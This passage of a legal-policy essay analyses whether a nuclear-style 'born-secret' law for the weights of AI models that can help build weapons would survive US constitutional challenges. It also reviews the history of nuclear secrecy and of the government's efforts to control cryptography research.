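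*Selling access.* The company keeps the weights and customers receive text, so restricting the service burdens something that looks like speech, whether or not the weights themselves count as speech. Mark and Scher regard the output as the user's own speech, amplified by a tool. Yet access is the easiest of the three acts to regulate lightly, because the company can block a few dangerous answers and leave the rest alone. A duty to refuse requests for nerve agent recipes would be content-based but would still have a good chance of surviving strict scrutiny. It also has some support in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), where a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers, which no AI company would concede. An order to close the service would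 be much harder to defend, since it would deprive every customer of lawful answers to stop a few unlawful ones.

A permit scheme would also make developers disclose information about their models, and a company may have a right not to speak. Reason (2026) describes a ruling that California can probably require developers to publish summaries of their training data, because the law compels only commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that such state laws may still face First Amendment problems. Requiring a confidential report to a regulator should be easier to defend than requiring a public one.

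### When a developer can't know

Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. A born-secret law for model weights seems to violate that requirement, because a developer may own a covered model for weeks before a test reveals what it can do.

The vagueness objection is weaker than it looks. A law is vague only if its meaning is unclear, so a developer's uncertainty about what its model can do would not make the law vague. When Defense Distributed complained that nobody could tell which files "may be used" to print a gun, the Third Circuit, quoting the Supreme Court, answered that a statute is vague if it is unclear what fact must be proved, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. Warren had likewise found that the Atomic Energy Act was not vague as applied to the magazine, but that was an easy case because the editors had told the department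 in a letter that the article described the design and manufacture of hydrogen weapons.

A statute that forbade only "serious uplift" could still be struck down as vague, because two experts might agree on every test result and disagree about whether the help was serious. A secret threshold would be worse, because it would give developers no notice at all. The obvious remedy is to make releasing the weights an offence only if the government has already told the developer in writing that they are covered. The developer would then have full notice. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), when it upheld the Espionage Act's broad phrase "relating to the national defense" partly because the prosecutor also had to prove bad faith.

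With this remedy, the law is no longer quite a born-secret law, because nobody can go to prison until an official has acted, even though the weights may in theory be secret from the beginning.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A company that had spent a billion dollars on a model and could then neither sell nor publish it would claim compensation.

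Model weights can be property under the Takings Clause. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's trade secrets were property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data the company submitted after the law allowed disclosure. A developer that began training after Congress passed a secrecy law would be in a similar position because it would know the risk, while one that had already finished its model when the law passed would have a stronger claim.

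Whether the government owed compensation would depend largely on what it did with the model's weights. If it seized them for use in its own laboratories, it would very probably have to pay, as it did in effect for the raisin crop in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). If it only banned their sale, it might owe nothing. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld an uncompensated ban on selling artefacts made of eagle feathers, which owners could still keep, display or give away. A company that could still use a secret model inside a guarded building, or sell filtered answers from it, would be more like the feather owners than the raisin growers.

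A claim for compensation seldom stops a law from operating. The owner normally sues for money afterwards, and courts do not block the government's action as long as the owner can do so. Congress set a useful precedent in the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets inventors claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order. A similar clause for model weights would be expensive, but it would shift the dispute from whether the law is valid to how much the government owes. It would also give officials a reason not to classify models carelessly.

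### Secret evidence

To prove that a model is dangerous, the government may have to show the judge the model's answers, which are secret, and compare them with what foreign weapons programmes know. The company would then have to contest evidence that its executives could not see.

In the *Progressive* case, the court issued a protective order over sensitive filings, and two of the Argonne scientists needed security clearances before they could help the defence. Morland and the editors refused to get clearances because they would have had to sign secrecy agreements that could have stopped them publishing. As a result, they did not see the secret filings in their own case. The Energy Department, which was suing the magazine, also decided who could be cleared to defend it, though DeVolpi and colleagues say the department was helpful.

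In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence and to a chance to answer it, but not to the secret evidence. Criminal defendants have more protection. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may accept an unclassified summary in place of a secret document only if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence, and may dismiss charges if the government won't disclose what a fair trial requires.

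An AI company's case would probably follow *Ralls*. That approach would work tolerably well if the unclassified evidence included something useful, such as the model's score on a named test that it had passed. It would work badly if the company were told only that officials had found serious uplift. Mark and Scher recommend that the law state what entitlement a developer has to build its model and when that entitlement begins, which would settle what process the developer is owed. A statute should also give the company cleared lawyers and at least one cleared expert of its own choosing, with a deadline for granting the clearances. Without an expert, the lawyers could read the evidence but could hardly tell whether a virologist had made a mistake.

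### What Congress would have to say

An agency that tried to create this regime by itself would almost certainly lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a plan to move electricity generation away from coal under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a question of great economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, though a judge may still find that reading persuasive if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

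A regulation that stretched "all data concerning" atomic weapons to cover general-purpose AI models would be hard to defend under both decisions. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approval rules for AI raise a major question, citing more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. They see a similar problem with the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI. That law exists to secure supplies for national defence, which a ban on releasing a model would not do.

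The government's one fair reply is a 2025 concurrence in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh observed that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where Presidents traditionally have more freedom. The concurrence might help the government defend a narrow order about one model that gave out bomb designs. But it is a weak basis for regulating an entire industry, and the rest of the Court has not adopted it.

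If Congress passes a clear law, this objection mostly disappears. Congress may not delegate its power to legislate, but it may let an agency fill in the details if the law supplies an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. Courts rarely find that a law lacks one, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court rejected another such challenge. A statute that named the weapons, described the kind of help it covered and told the Energy Department to set the tests should be enough, even if it didn't contain the thresholds themselves.

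The agency would still have to give reasons for its rules. A court can set aside a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", such as one that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the agency's own evidence. When Anthropic changed the warning threshold on its virus test, it could simply announce the change, but a government department might have to justify such a change to a judge.

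### The strongest and weakest versions

The law most likely to survive in court would begin with a duty to guard the weights. Requiring a company to store them securely, limit who can copy them and report theft does not stop anyone from speaking, and the government imposes comparable duties on people who hold dangerous pathogens. Congress could add a ban on publishing a model's weights that would take effect once cleared specialists had tested the model and officials had notified the company in writing. If the law defined the danger by what the model enables people to do, required a prompt court hearing and provided compensation for models it made secret retroactively, it would probably survive even if the court regarded weights as speech. A company that had accepted the same duties in a government contract would have even weaker grounds for a challenge.

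A born-secret law for AI would be most vulnerable in court if it closely copied the Atomic Energy Act's definition. Such a law would make "all data concerning" dangerous AI secret from birth, including privately funded research by private engineers, and would punish people for publishing it even if no official had reviewed it. The government would have to defend a classic prior restraint on scientific papers, with criminal penalties and an unclear boundary on what is covered, and its argument that a paper could lead to a weapon would be speculative. Its best precedent would be a preliminary injunction, never reviewed on appeal, in a case about the hydrogen bomb.

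## What did nuclear secrecy achieve, and what did it cost private industry?

A judge deciding whether a secrecy law for AI violates the First Amendment would want to know whether the nuclear law worked. The United States has kept bomb designs secret for more than eighty years, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how many would have them if the designs had been public. The best evidence of whether secrecy worked comes from cases where secrets leaked or outsiders worked them out.

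### Did secrecy slow the bomb's spread?

Secrecy probably helped against Germany. American physicists held back their most sensitive papers from 1940, including the one on graphite that might have led German scientists to correct their own graphite measurement. Quist describes another, by the Princeton physicist Louis Turner, on making plutonium in a reactor. That paper might have shown German scientists a second route to a bomb, perhaps an easier one than enriching uranium.

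The same silence had the opposite effect in Moscow. Early in 1942, a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading American names had disappeared from foreign journals. According to the report of the House Committee on Government Operations, he concluded that the Americans had made fission research secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a uranium bomb. By October, Igor Kurchatov had agreed to lead a Soviet project.

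Spies gave the Soviet bomb project much of what it needed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. DeVolpi and colleagues point out that Soviet scientists recognised for themselves that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, while secrecy left the American public no chance to debate whether to build one.

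Still, even with Fuchs's description, the Soviet Union took four years after the war to build a bomb, about as long as the Manhattan Project had taken without such help. Britain began its own bomb project in 1947 with scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but did not test a weapon until 1952. In a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapon designers to explain such delays. They argued that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down.

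The United States has lost some of this skill itself. When the National Nuclear Security Administration began to refurbish a submarine warhead in the 2000s, it found it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the original makers had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Although the agency had every relevant clearance and every surviving document, it needed years to recover the method.

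The need for tacit skill is a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems, though it is usually part of the case. If documents leave out much of what a weapon builder needs, a stolen document does less harm, and keeping documents secret deserves less of the credit for the small number of nuclear states. The clearance system may have been better at controlling people than documents. It stopped experienced designers from teaching, publishing or taking jobs abroad, the main ways tacit skill spreads.

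The small number of nuclear states is weaker evidence that secrecy worked than it seems. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 of them by the 1970s, and there were fewer. West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden all had the scientists and industry to build a bomb but decided not to. Alliances, treaties and domestic politics explain those decisions much better than a lack of information does.

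### Designing a bomb from public sources

In 1964 the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test how much protection nuclear secrecy gave. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after officials' term for whichever state might get the bomb next. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily useful yield, using only unclassified literature. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff told them what the result would have been. One of the two left, and a third physicist took his place.

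The participants finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The government has released the laboratory's summary report only with heavy deletions. Two of the participants, David Dobson and Robert Selden, later said officials had told them the device would have worked, with a force similar to the Hiroshima bomb's.

This is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep a basic design from a state with a few good physicists, even in the 1960s. It is weaker evidence about how fast such a state could get a bomb, because the team never had to obtain plutonium, shape it or assemble anything. The answers to their imaginary experiments also helped the team considerably, since a real country would have needed laboratories and explosives experts to get them.

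The case of John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who designed a bomb on paper, is more famous but is weaker evidence, because nobody has publicly established whether his design would have worked. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised his paper, which got an A.

The public record gives little support to the common claim, which Zhang and Henderson repeat, that the government classified Phillips's paper. In 1980 Representative McCloskey told the House Committee on Government Operations about nine people whose work the government had classified, although they had written it in good faith from what they believed was published information. Phillips was not among them. McCloskey did name Dimitri Rotow, a Harvard student who found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos in 1978 and used it to write a paper, which the Energy Department then classified. Later writers may have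 confused the two students. The claim is best treated as unproven unless an official determination about Phillips's paper emerges, though on the government's theory the paper could have been Restricted Data without such a determination.

### Uranium, plutonium and A. Q. Khan

A finished design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large and conspicuous industry. The need for that industry explains more of the history of nuclear proliferation than secrecy about design does. DeVolpi and colleagues reviewed Morland's hydrogen bomb article and judged that any country starting from it would still need a multibillion-dollar programme and advanced technology.

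Iraq's bomb program is close to a natural experiment on the effects of declassification. In the 1980s its scientists chose to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a Manhattan Project method that the United States had later abandoned and largely declassified. Iraq therefore had much of the information, as well as oil money and thousands of staff, but by the Gulf War of 1991 it had still not made enough material for one bomb. Declassification did some harm by giving Iraq a method to copy, but producing the material remained the obstacle.

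Officials also controlled equipment directly, which didn't depend on keeping information secret. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council tried to buy centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that the American occupation authorities refused the request.

Control of materials and control of information overlap, however, in the knowledge of how to make the material. Secrecy about enrichment mattered more than secrecy about bombs because gas centrifuges made enrichment much easier to hide. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving gas richer in the lighter isotope that bombs need. A centrifuge plant can be small and uses a fraction of the electricity of the older method, gaseous diffusion. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy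 Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) quotes a report that the Union Carbide Nuclear Company wrote for the Commission over fifty years earlier, which warned that building a small clandestine plant "would not be too difficult".

Nuclear secrecy did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium with centrifuges. His job included translating secret technical documents. He went home at the end of 1975 with the designs and the names of the companies that supplied the parts. Even with the designs and European firms willing to sell it components, Pakistan then needed most of a decade to enrich enough uranium for a weapon.

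Khan later sold the centrifuge technology he had stolen. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* reports that he admitted running a smuggling ring that supplied centrifuges to at least three nations. They were Iran, Libya and North Korea. American law did not apply to the Dutch subcontractor that employed him, although in 1960 Washington had persuaded the Dutch and West German governments to classify their centrifuge work. The theft was also an ordinary insider case, since Khan's employer had given him the documents to translate.

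The evidence suggests that secrecy about bomb design delayed the Soviet Union by a year or two, and weaker states perhaps longer. Control of uranium and plutonium accounted for most of the remaining delay. Secrecy about enrichment supported that control for about fifteen years, until a supplier's employee took the designs home.

### Private centrifuge research in the 1960s

The rule's effect on business is easier to trace, because three groups of private companies found that their own work was Restricted Data. The first group was the centrifuge companies. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had developed a light, efficient centrifuge and described it in a 1960 report. Several American companies then asked the Atomic Energy Commission whether they could begin their own centrifuge research.

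The Commission could not easily refuse. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, and the German and Dutch programmes were commercial and, according to the National Security Archive, unclassified. If the Commission shut out American companies, they would lose a market that the US government wanted them to win.

According to Hewlett's history in the House Committee on Government Operations report, the Commission's staff proposed in 1960 to let companies see its centrifuge secrets under access permits. In exchange, each company would give the Commission all its technical data and license its inventions for government use, with royalties. Companies that wanted no government secrets would have been exempt, but the staff soon reconsidered this exemption. From April 20, 1961, the permit rules applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data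 information is desired", so a company working entirely from its own ideas had to accept the same conditions as one that used the government's.

By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were well ahead of the private companies, and the staff thought it prudent to cut the companies off from government centrifuge data. The staff also considered banning any circulation of private centrifuge work, but dropped the idea because it would have raised, "in the sharpest focus", the question of whether the government was taking property without paying. Quist records that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission instead asked four companies with permits to stop their research, and that all four complied.

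A few years later the government changed its mind and decided that private industry should build the country's next enrichment plants. Abajian and Fishman described the result in "Supplying enriched uranium" (*Physics Today*, August 1973). Both worked for Electro-Nucleonics, a centrifuge company, so they had an interest in the outcome. The Commission had given seven chosen companies, including theirs, access to its classified enrichment technology, but it had still not declassified precise cost figures. Abajian and Fishman called this one reason for industry's delay in serious planning. They estimated that the country would need new plants by the early 1980s, and nobody had started to build one. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had pooled their research in 1970 and expected to have three pilot plants in full operation by the autumn of 1974.

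Secrecy was only partly to blame for what followed. The government went on to develop centrifuges itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing* says that the Energy Department installed more than 1,300 machines at Oak Ridge and ran another 700 in Ohio, then closed the project in 1986 in favour of a laser process. Research on the laser process ended in 2000. Switching to lasers was a bad technical decision that officials could have made without any secrecy law. But secrecy did deprive the private companies of their early start, and it left one government department to decide for the whole country. Since 2010 Urenco has enriched uranium at a plant in New Mexico.

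### KMS Fusion

The second case began with Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and had consulted for Los Alamos in 1953. In 1968 the Commission sent him to a conference in Novosibirsk, where European and Soviet scientists described using lasers to heat fusion fuel. After he returned, he modelled the process on a computer under a classified government contract. He found that a laser could crush a pellet of fuel as well as heat it, and the calculations suggested that this would release far more energy. Brueckner was also consulting for KMS Industries, a Michigan company run by Keeve Siegel, who thought laser fusion could be a business.

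The work had a private sponsor and a commercial goal, but it was not a pure example of privately generated Restricted Data. Brueckner told the historian Wellerstein (2008), in *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, that he must have been aware of some overlap with the design of the hydrogen bomb. James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused him of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied that, but accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had shaped his early designs in some way.

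The Commission imposed secrecy on Brueckner's work in stages. In 1969 he went to the Commission's director of classification, who advised him to apply for patents. The Commission sent the applications to its weapons laboratories for review, and they objected strongly. Then a Commission security official told Brueckner that the work was classified and that he had to stop. Siegel's lawyers appealed, and in February 1970 the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, let the company go ahead if it treated the project as secret and protected it as a national laboratory would. The legal basis for this arrangement was one of the Commission's unpaid contracts.

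KMS did not know it had a competitor inside the government. Mehlhorn (2024), in *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy*, writes that Livermore had been running classified laser fusion experiments since 1963. In 1972 the Commission declassified some of the main principles, and Livermore scientists published them. Brueckner had no advance notice. He told Wellerstein he was upset because their article contained things that secrecy had kept out of his own papers. According to Inverse, which interviewed Wellerstein, Brueckner's patents had led to the declassification. The Commission was deciding what KMS could publish while its own laboratory competed with KMS for the credit.

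Siegel raised money from the Burmah Oil Company and hired about 40 scientists. In May 1974 KMS announced that it had produced fusion neutrons with a laser, a few months before Livermore did, but the output was far below Brueckner's predictions. He had expected to ignite the fuel with about a thousand joules of laser energy. When Livermore achieved ignition in 2022, its laser delivered about two million joules.

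Brueckner left in 1974, and Siegel died in 1975 after collapsing while testifying to Congress. The company depended on government work. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) that the company had met its contracts for 1976 and 1977 and had made unique contributions to manufacturing fuel targets. Mehlhorn says it closed in 1993 after competitors won its government contract.

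Physics, not secrecy, ruined the business. Brueckner thought the Commission had been strict but reasonable, and had delayed the company by only a few months, though Wellerstein adds that letters from the time suggest a less friendly relationship. The Commission had also asked Livermore to check Brueckner's calculations with the lab's secret computer program, which predicted a yield about a thousand times lower than his. KMS did not know this when it spent its investors' money on the laser, a larger cost that Brueckner did not count. An openly published program might have saved most of that money.

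### SILEX

Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed the third technology, SILEX, which enriches uranium with lasers. A SILEX plant might be even smaller than a centrifuge plant, and scientists have warned that it would be easier to conceal. In 1996 Silex licensed the process to the United States Enrichment Corporation. In 1999 the United States and Australia signed the agreement that the Atomic Energy Act requires for sharing Restricted Data abroad.

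The Energy Secretary classified the process in June 2001, almost five years after the licence. In theory the information had been secret since an Australian scientist first wrote it down, though American law did not apply in Sydney. In practice, both governments relied on the treaty, which gave them a legal basis to protect the technology and allowed the companies to carry on.

The business moved slowly for reasons other than secrecy. The American partner withdrew in 2003, and General Electric took over the licence a few years later. Federal regulators approved a commercial plant in North Carolina in 2012, but nobody built it because the Fukushima accident had depressed demand for enriched uranium. GE's nuclear venture pulled out in 2016, and Silex bought a controlling share of the project in 2021, with a Canadian uranium producer as its partner. Twenty years after the classification, the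 process had yet to enrich uranium commercially, but the companies had still been able to sell licences, change partners and win regulatory approval despite the secrecy.

None of these companies fought the government in court. Quist notes that the case against *The Progressive* is the only one in which the government has sued a private party that refused to comply with the rules on Restricted Data. Companies had good reason to cooperate, because they needed the Commission's data, its licences to handle uranium and, eventually, its contracts. An AI developer that buys its own chips and trains on public text needs much less from the Energy Department, so it would have more reason to sue.

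### What over-classification cost

The information that caused the companies trouble was at least arguably dangerous, but officials also classified a great deal that was not. Several official reviews have tried to measure the result. The best known is the 1997 report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. It described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and effects the public can't see. About two million officials and another million people in industry could mark documents as secret. Estimates at the time put the cost of secrecy in 1995 at about $5.6 billion, roughly half of it borne by industry. The commission also argued that the government would protect its important secrets better if it had fewer of them.

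A mistake at Los Alamos illustrates that argument. Officials reviewing huge numbers of papers had declassified a sensitive weapons report by mistake, and it sat in the library until Rotow copied it. Meanwhile, the Energy Department was classifying complaints about its own conduct. In 1979 the four Argonne scientists who had reviewed the hydrogen bomb article wrote to Senator John Glenn, alleging that the department was misusing classification. According to McCloskey's account for the House Committee on Government Operations, the department classified their letter, then released it one day before a congressional hearing on the subject. It also classified a memo in which two Livermore scientists discussed declassifying laser fusion.

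In an April 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission directed staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might turn public opinion against the Commission or lead to lawsuits. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton had appointed, published the memo in 1995. Doctors had injected some hospital patients with plutonium, and secrecy helped keep that from the public for decades. An embarrassing safety test could tempt an AI company or its regulator to use secrecy in the same way. A secrecy statute should therefore forbid officials to classify anything in order to hide a mistake, as the executive orders on ordinary secrets already do.

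Secrecy can also cause accidents. The Manhattan Project told workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks, and Quist reports an allegation that this almost led to an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge. An engineer who doesn't know what a secret AI model can do would have trouble noticing when it behaves dangerously.

Some of the costs to companies were absurd. Before he founded KMS, Siegel had run Conductron, a Michigan company that made radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft. The Air Force classified the tile material because a laboratory could have worked out its properties from a sample. By 1970 Conductron had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. The House Committee on Government Operations found that destroying the waste tiles would have cost around $650,000 and required a blast furnace. Molten residue would have stuck to the furnace walls, so the furnace would have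 become Confidential too. The Air Force declassified the tiles instead, but the secrecy order on the company's patent application stayed in force for more than four years. These were ordinary defence secrets, not Restricted Data, but AI companies could easily face the same problem, since secret weights leave traces in backups, smaller models and test results.

A category fixed by statute is also hard to change. Officials can't return nuclear data to the Restricted Data category after removing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reports that in 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu had to ask Congress to change the Act because some weapon-design information had too little protection. An advisory board's proposal to loosen another part of the system also required legislation. The board wanted the military nuclear data called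 Formerly Restricted Data to be reviewed in the normal way once they were more than 25 years old.

### How model weights compare

Model weights have some, but not all, of the features that made nuclear secrecy useful. In a few respects, they would be easier to protect than a bomb design.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons information | Weights of a weapons-capable model | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to a hostile state | High | High, if the model knows something the state's experts don't | Yes |
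| Recall after a leak | Impossible | Impossible | Yes |
| Number of original makers | A few state programmes | A few companies with very large data centres | Largely |
| Owner at the start | The government, for nearly everything | Private companies with customers and investors | No |
| What a thief still needs | Uranium or plutonium, which governments control | Computers, which are on general sale, and then the materials for the weapon | Only in part |
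| Tacit skill | Mostly missing from documents | Partly supplied, because the model can answer questions and correct mistakes | No |
| Size | A few drawings, or what one person can remember | A very large file that nobody can memorise | No |
| Rediscovery | Any good team can reach the same physics | A rival gets different weights that may have the same ability | Largely |
| How long the advantage lasts | Years or decades | Until someone else trains a similar model | No |

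Fuchs could explain a bomb in conversation, and Khan could carry away what he had read, but a model's weights are too large a file to steal that way. Secrecy should therefore work better for weights than it did for bomb designs, provided that the company notices in time if someone copies the file.

The biggest problem with applying the nuclear secrecy model to AI is the lack of comparable control over biological materials. Nuclear secrets leaked repeatedly, but the world stayed fairly safe because anyone who obtained them still had to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. That barrier remains for AI models that can help with nuclear weapons. It is much lower for biological weapons, because a small amount of a virus can be enough and many of the supplies are ordinary laboratory goods. A secrecy law for models that can help with biological weapons would therefore have to succeed by itself more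 often than the nuclear law did.

Stolen model weights might also supply some of the tacit skill that stolen nuclear documents left out. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description and still needed people who could cast, machine and test. A model can't do the manual work, but it can repeatedly look at failed results and suggest what went wrong, which is a large part of what an experienced colleague does for a beginner. Khan's engineers could not get such help from a stolen report. The nuclear record therefore probably understates the damage that a theft of weights could do.

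## What happened when the government tried to control cryptography?

Anyone who stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium to use it. Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, requires no scarce material, and a good programmer can turn a published method into working software in days. Cryptography is therefore a harder test of secrecy than the bomb was. The controls mainly affected professors and companies that had never sought secret information from the government.

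Until the mid-1970s most American experts in cryptography worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later three researchers at MIT invented RSA, a practical system of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can read it. None of the five worked for the NSA, and banks and computer companies wanted their inventions.

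### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published many of the new cryptography papers. He warned that authors and conference speakers might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, under which the State Department licenses weapons exports. Those rules covered encryption devices and technical data about them, and sharing such data with foreigners through journals or conferences could count as exporting it. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA.

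Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at Cornell that October. Stanford's lawyer thought the talks were legal and promised to defend Hellman, but advised against letting the students take the risk, so Hellman read their papers himself. The MIT group had promised a copy of its paper to any reader of *Scientific American* who sent an envelope, but it stopped mailing copies for several months.

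A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Though he had no authority, his letter had briefly silenced two leading universities, whose lawyers could not be sure that he was wrong. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the First Amendment did not allow the State Department to apply the arms rules to private researchers' papers, because the standards were vague and the rules did not provide for prompt review by a judge. The State Department left the rules in force anyway.

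### Secrecy orders on inventions

The NSA did have a firm legal power over anyone who applied for a patent. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device in October 1977. The following April, the Patent Office ordered him not to discuss the invention, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the NSA had the order lifted in June. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order that spring for a cheap voice scrambler and got it lifted in October after a press campaign.

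The Patent Office issued both orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Its examiners pick out applications in fields the defence agencies have listed, and the agencies' specialists read them. If the head of an agency believes disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue an order and cannot lift it until the agency agrees. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

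The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. In the early 2020s it was again around 6,000. Many of the early orders lasted for decades because Congress had tied them to the national emergency that President Truman declared during the Korean War. For this purpose, the emergency did not end until March 1979.

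The standard is loose enough to give odd results. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's secret hull paint and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time. But a patent application, he said, was "a book which tells the complete story". The Navy later developed another paint for the same purpose, patented it without a secrecy order and licensed it to 24 companies.

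If an inventor and the agency can't agree on compensation for the damage or for the government's use of the invention, the agency may pay up to three-quarters of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, although its patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders. The department had denied ten claims and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. It argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government didn't buy. A compensation clause in a law on model weights would therefore restrain officials only if it set deadlines and specified how to value a model that nobody had been allowed to sell.

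The Act is much narrower than a born-secret rule, because it takes effect only when an official issues an order and applies only to people who want a patent. The House committee complained that this left private inventors, whom the patent board called "John Does", to choose between publishing without legal protection and risking confiscation. Most academic cryptographers could just publish. An AI company could avoid the Act even more easily, since it has no reason to put its weights in a patent application.

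### Inman's case for a law

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA the same month Meyer wrote his letter. He took the unusual step of arguing his case in public, first in an interview with *Science* in 1978 and then in a speech in January 1979. He feared that published research would lead foreign governments to adopt codes the NSA could not read and expose weaknesses in American codes. An outside researcher might also unknowingly reproduce one of the agency's secret methods, and the agency could not warn him without confirming the secret.

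Inman thought the government had too little power over private cryptography research, and he was right about the law. Ordinary classification and the Invention Secrecy Act could not stop a private researcher from publishing a journal article, and the Justice Department advised that the arms rules could not either. That left the Atomic Energy Act as the only model for such a power.

He may not have wanted to follow that model as closely as later accounts suggest. James Bamford wrote in *The Puzzle Palace* (1982), a history of the agency, that Inman wanted the same authority over cryptology that the Energy Department had over atomic research, which would have made private work in the field born classified. The proposals that the agency's lawyers discussed with academics in 1980 were narrower. Like the Act, they would have applied to private citizens, but they would not have made work secret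 automatically. Authors would have had to submit a limited core of cryptographic work before publication, and an official would have had to object to a particular paper to restrict it.

Applying the Act's wording to cryptography would have been unworkable. RSA is secure only as long as nobody has a fast way to find the prime factors of a very large number. Mathematicians had studied that problem for centuries before it had any military use. If Congress had made "all data concerning" codes secret, a number theorist could have produced classified information by writing about primes.

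### Voluntary review

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review, in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed, and an author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two members and the President's science adviser would choose three. The committee could only advise, and authors would remain free to publish.

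Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He objected that the agency had never shown the group evidence that any published paper had caused harm, and that even voluntary review would steer good researchers away from the subject. Private companies needed strong codes to protect their own data, and he thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

The system had little effect, good or bad. Some researchers sent in their papers, the agency asked for changes to a few, and many others never took part. The system failed most visibly in 1989, when the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption software. Its author was Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had stood in for at Cornell. Xerox agreed, but someone with a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action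 against him.

The system did not cover foreign researchers at all. In January 1987 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a method for proving that one knows a password without revealing it. The inventors, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had already lectured on the method abroad and at American universities. The order required them to warn every American who had heard about it to keep quiet. The government withdrew the order within weeks, and researchers credited the NSA, which understood better than the Army officials behind the order how pointless it was.

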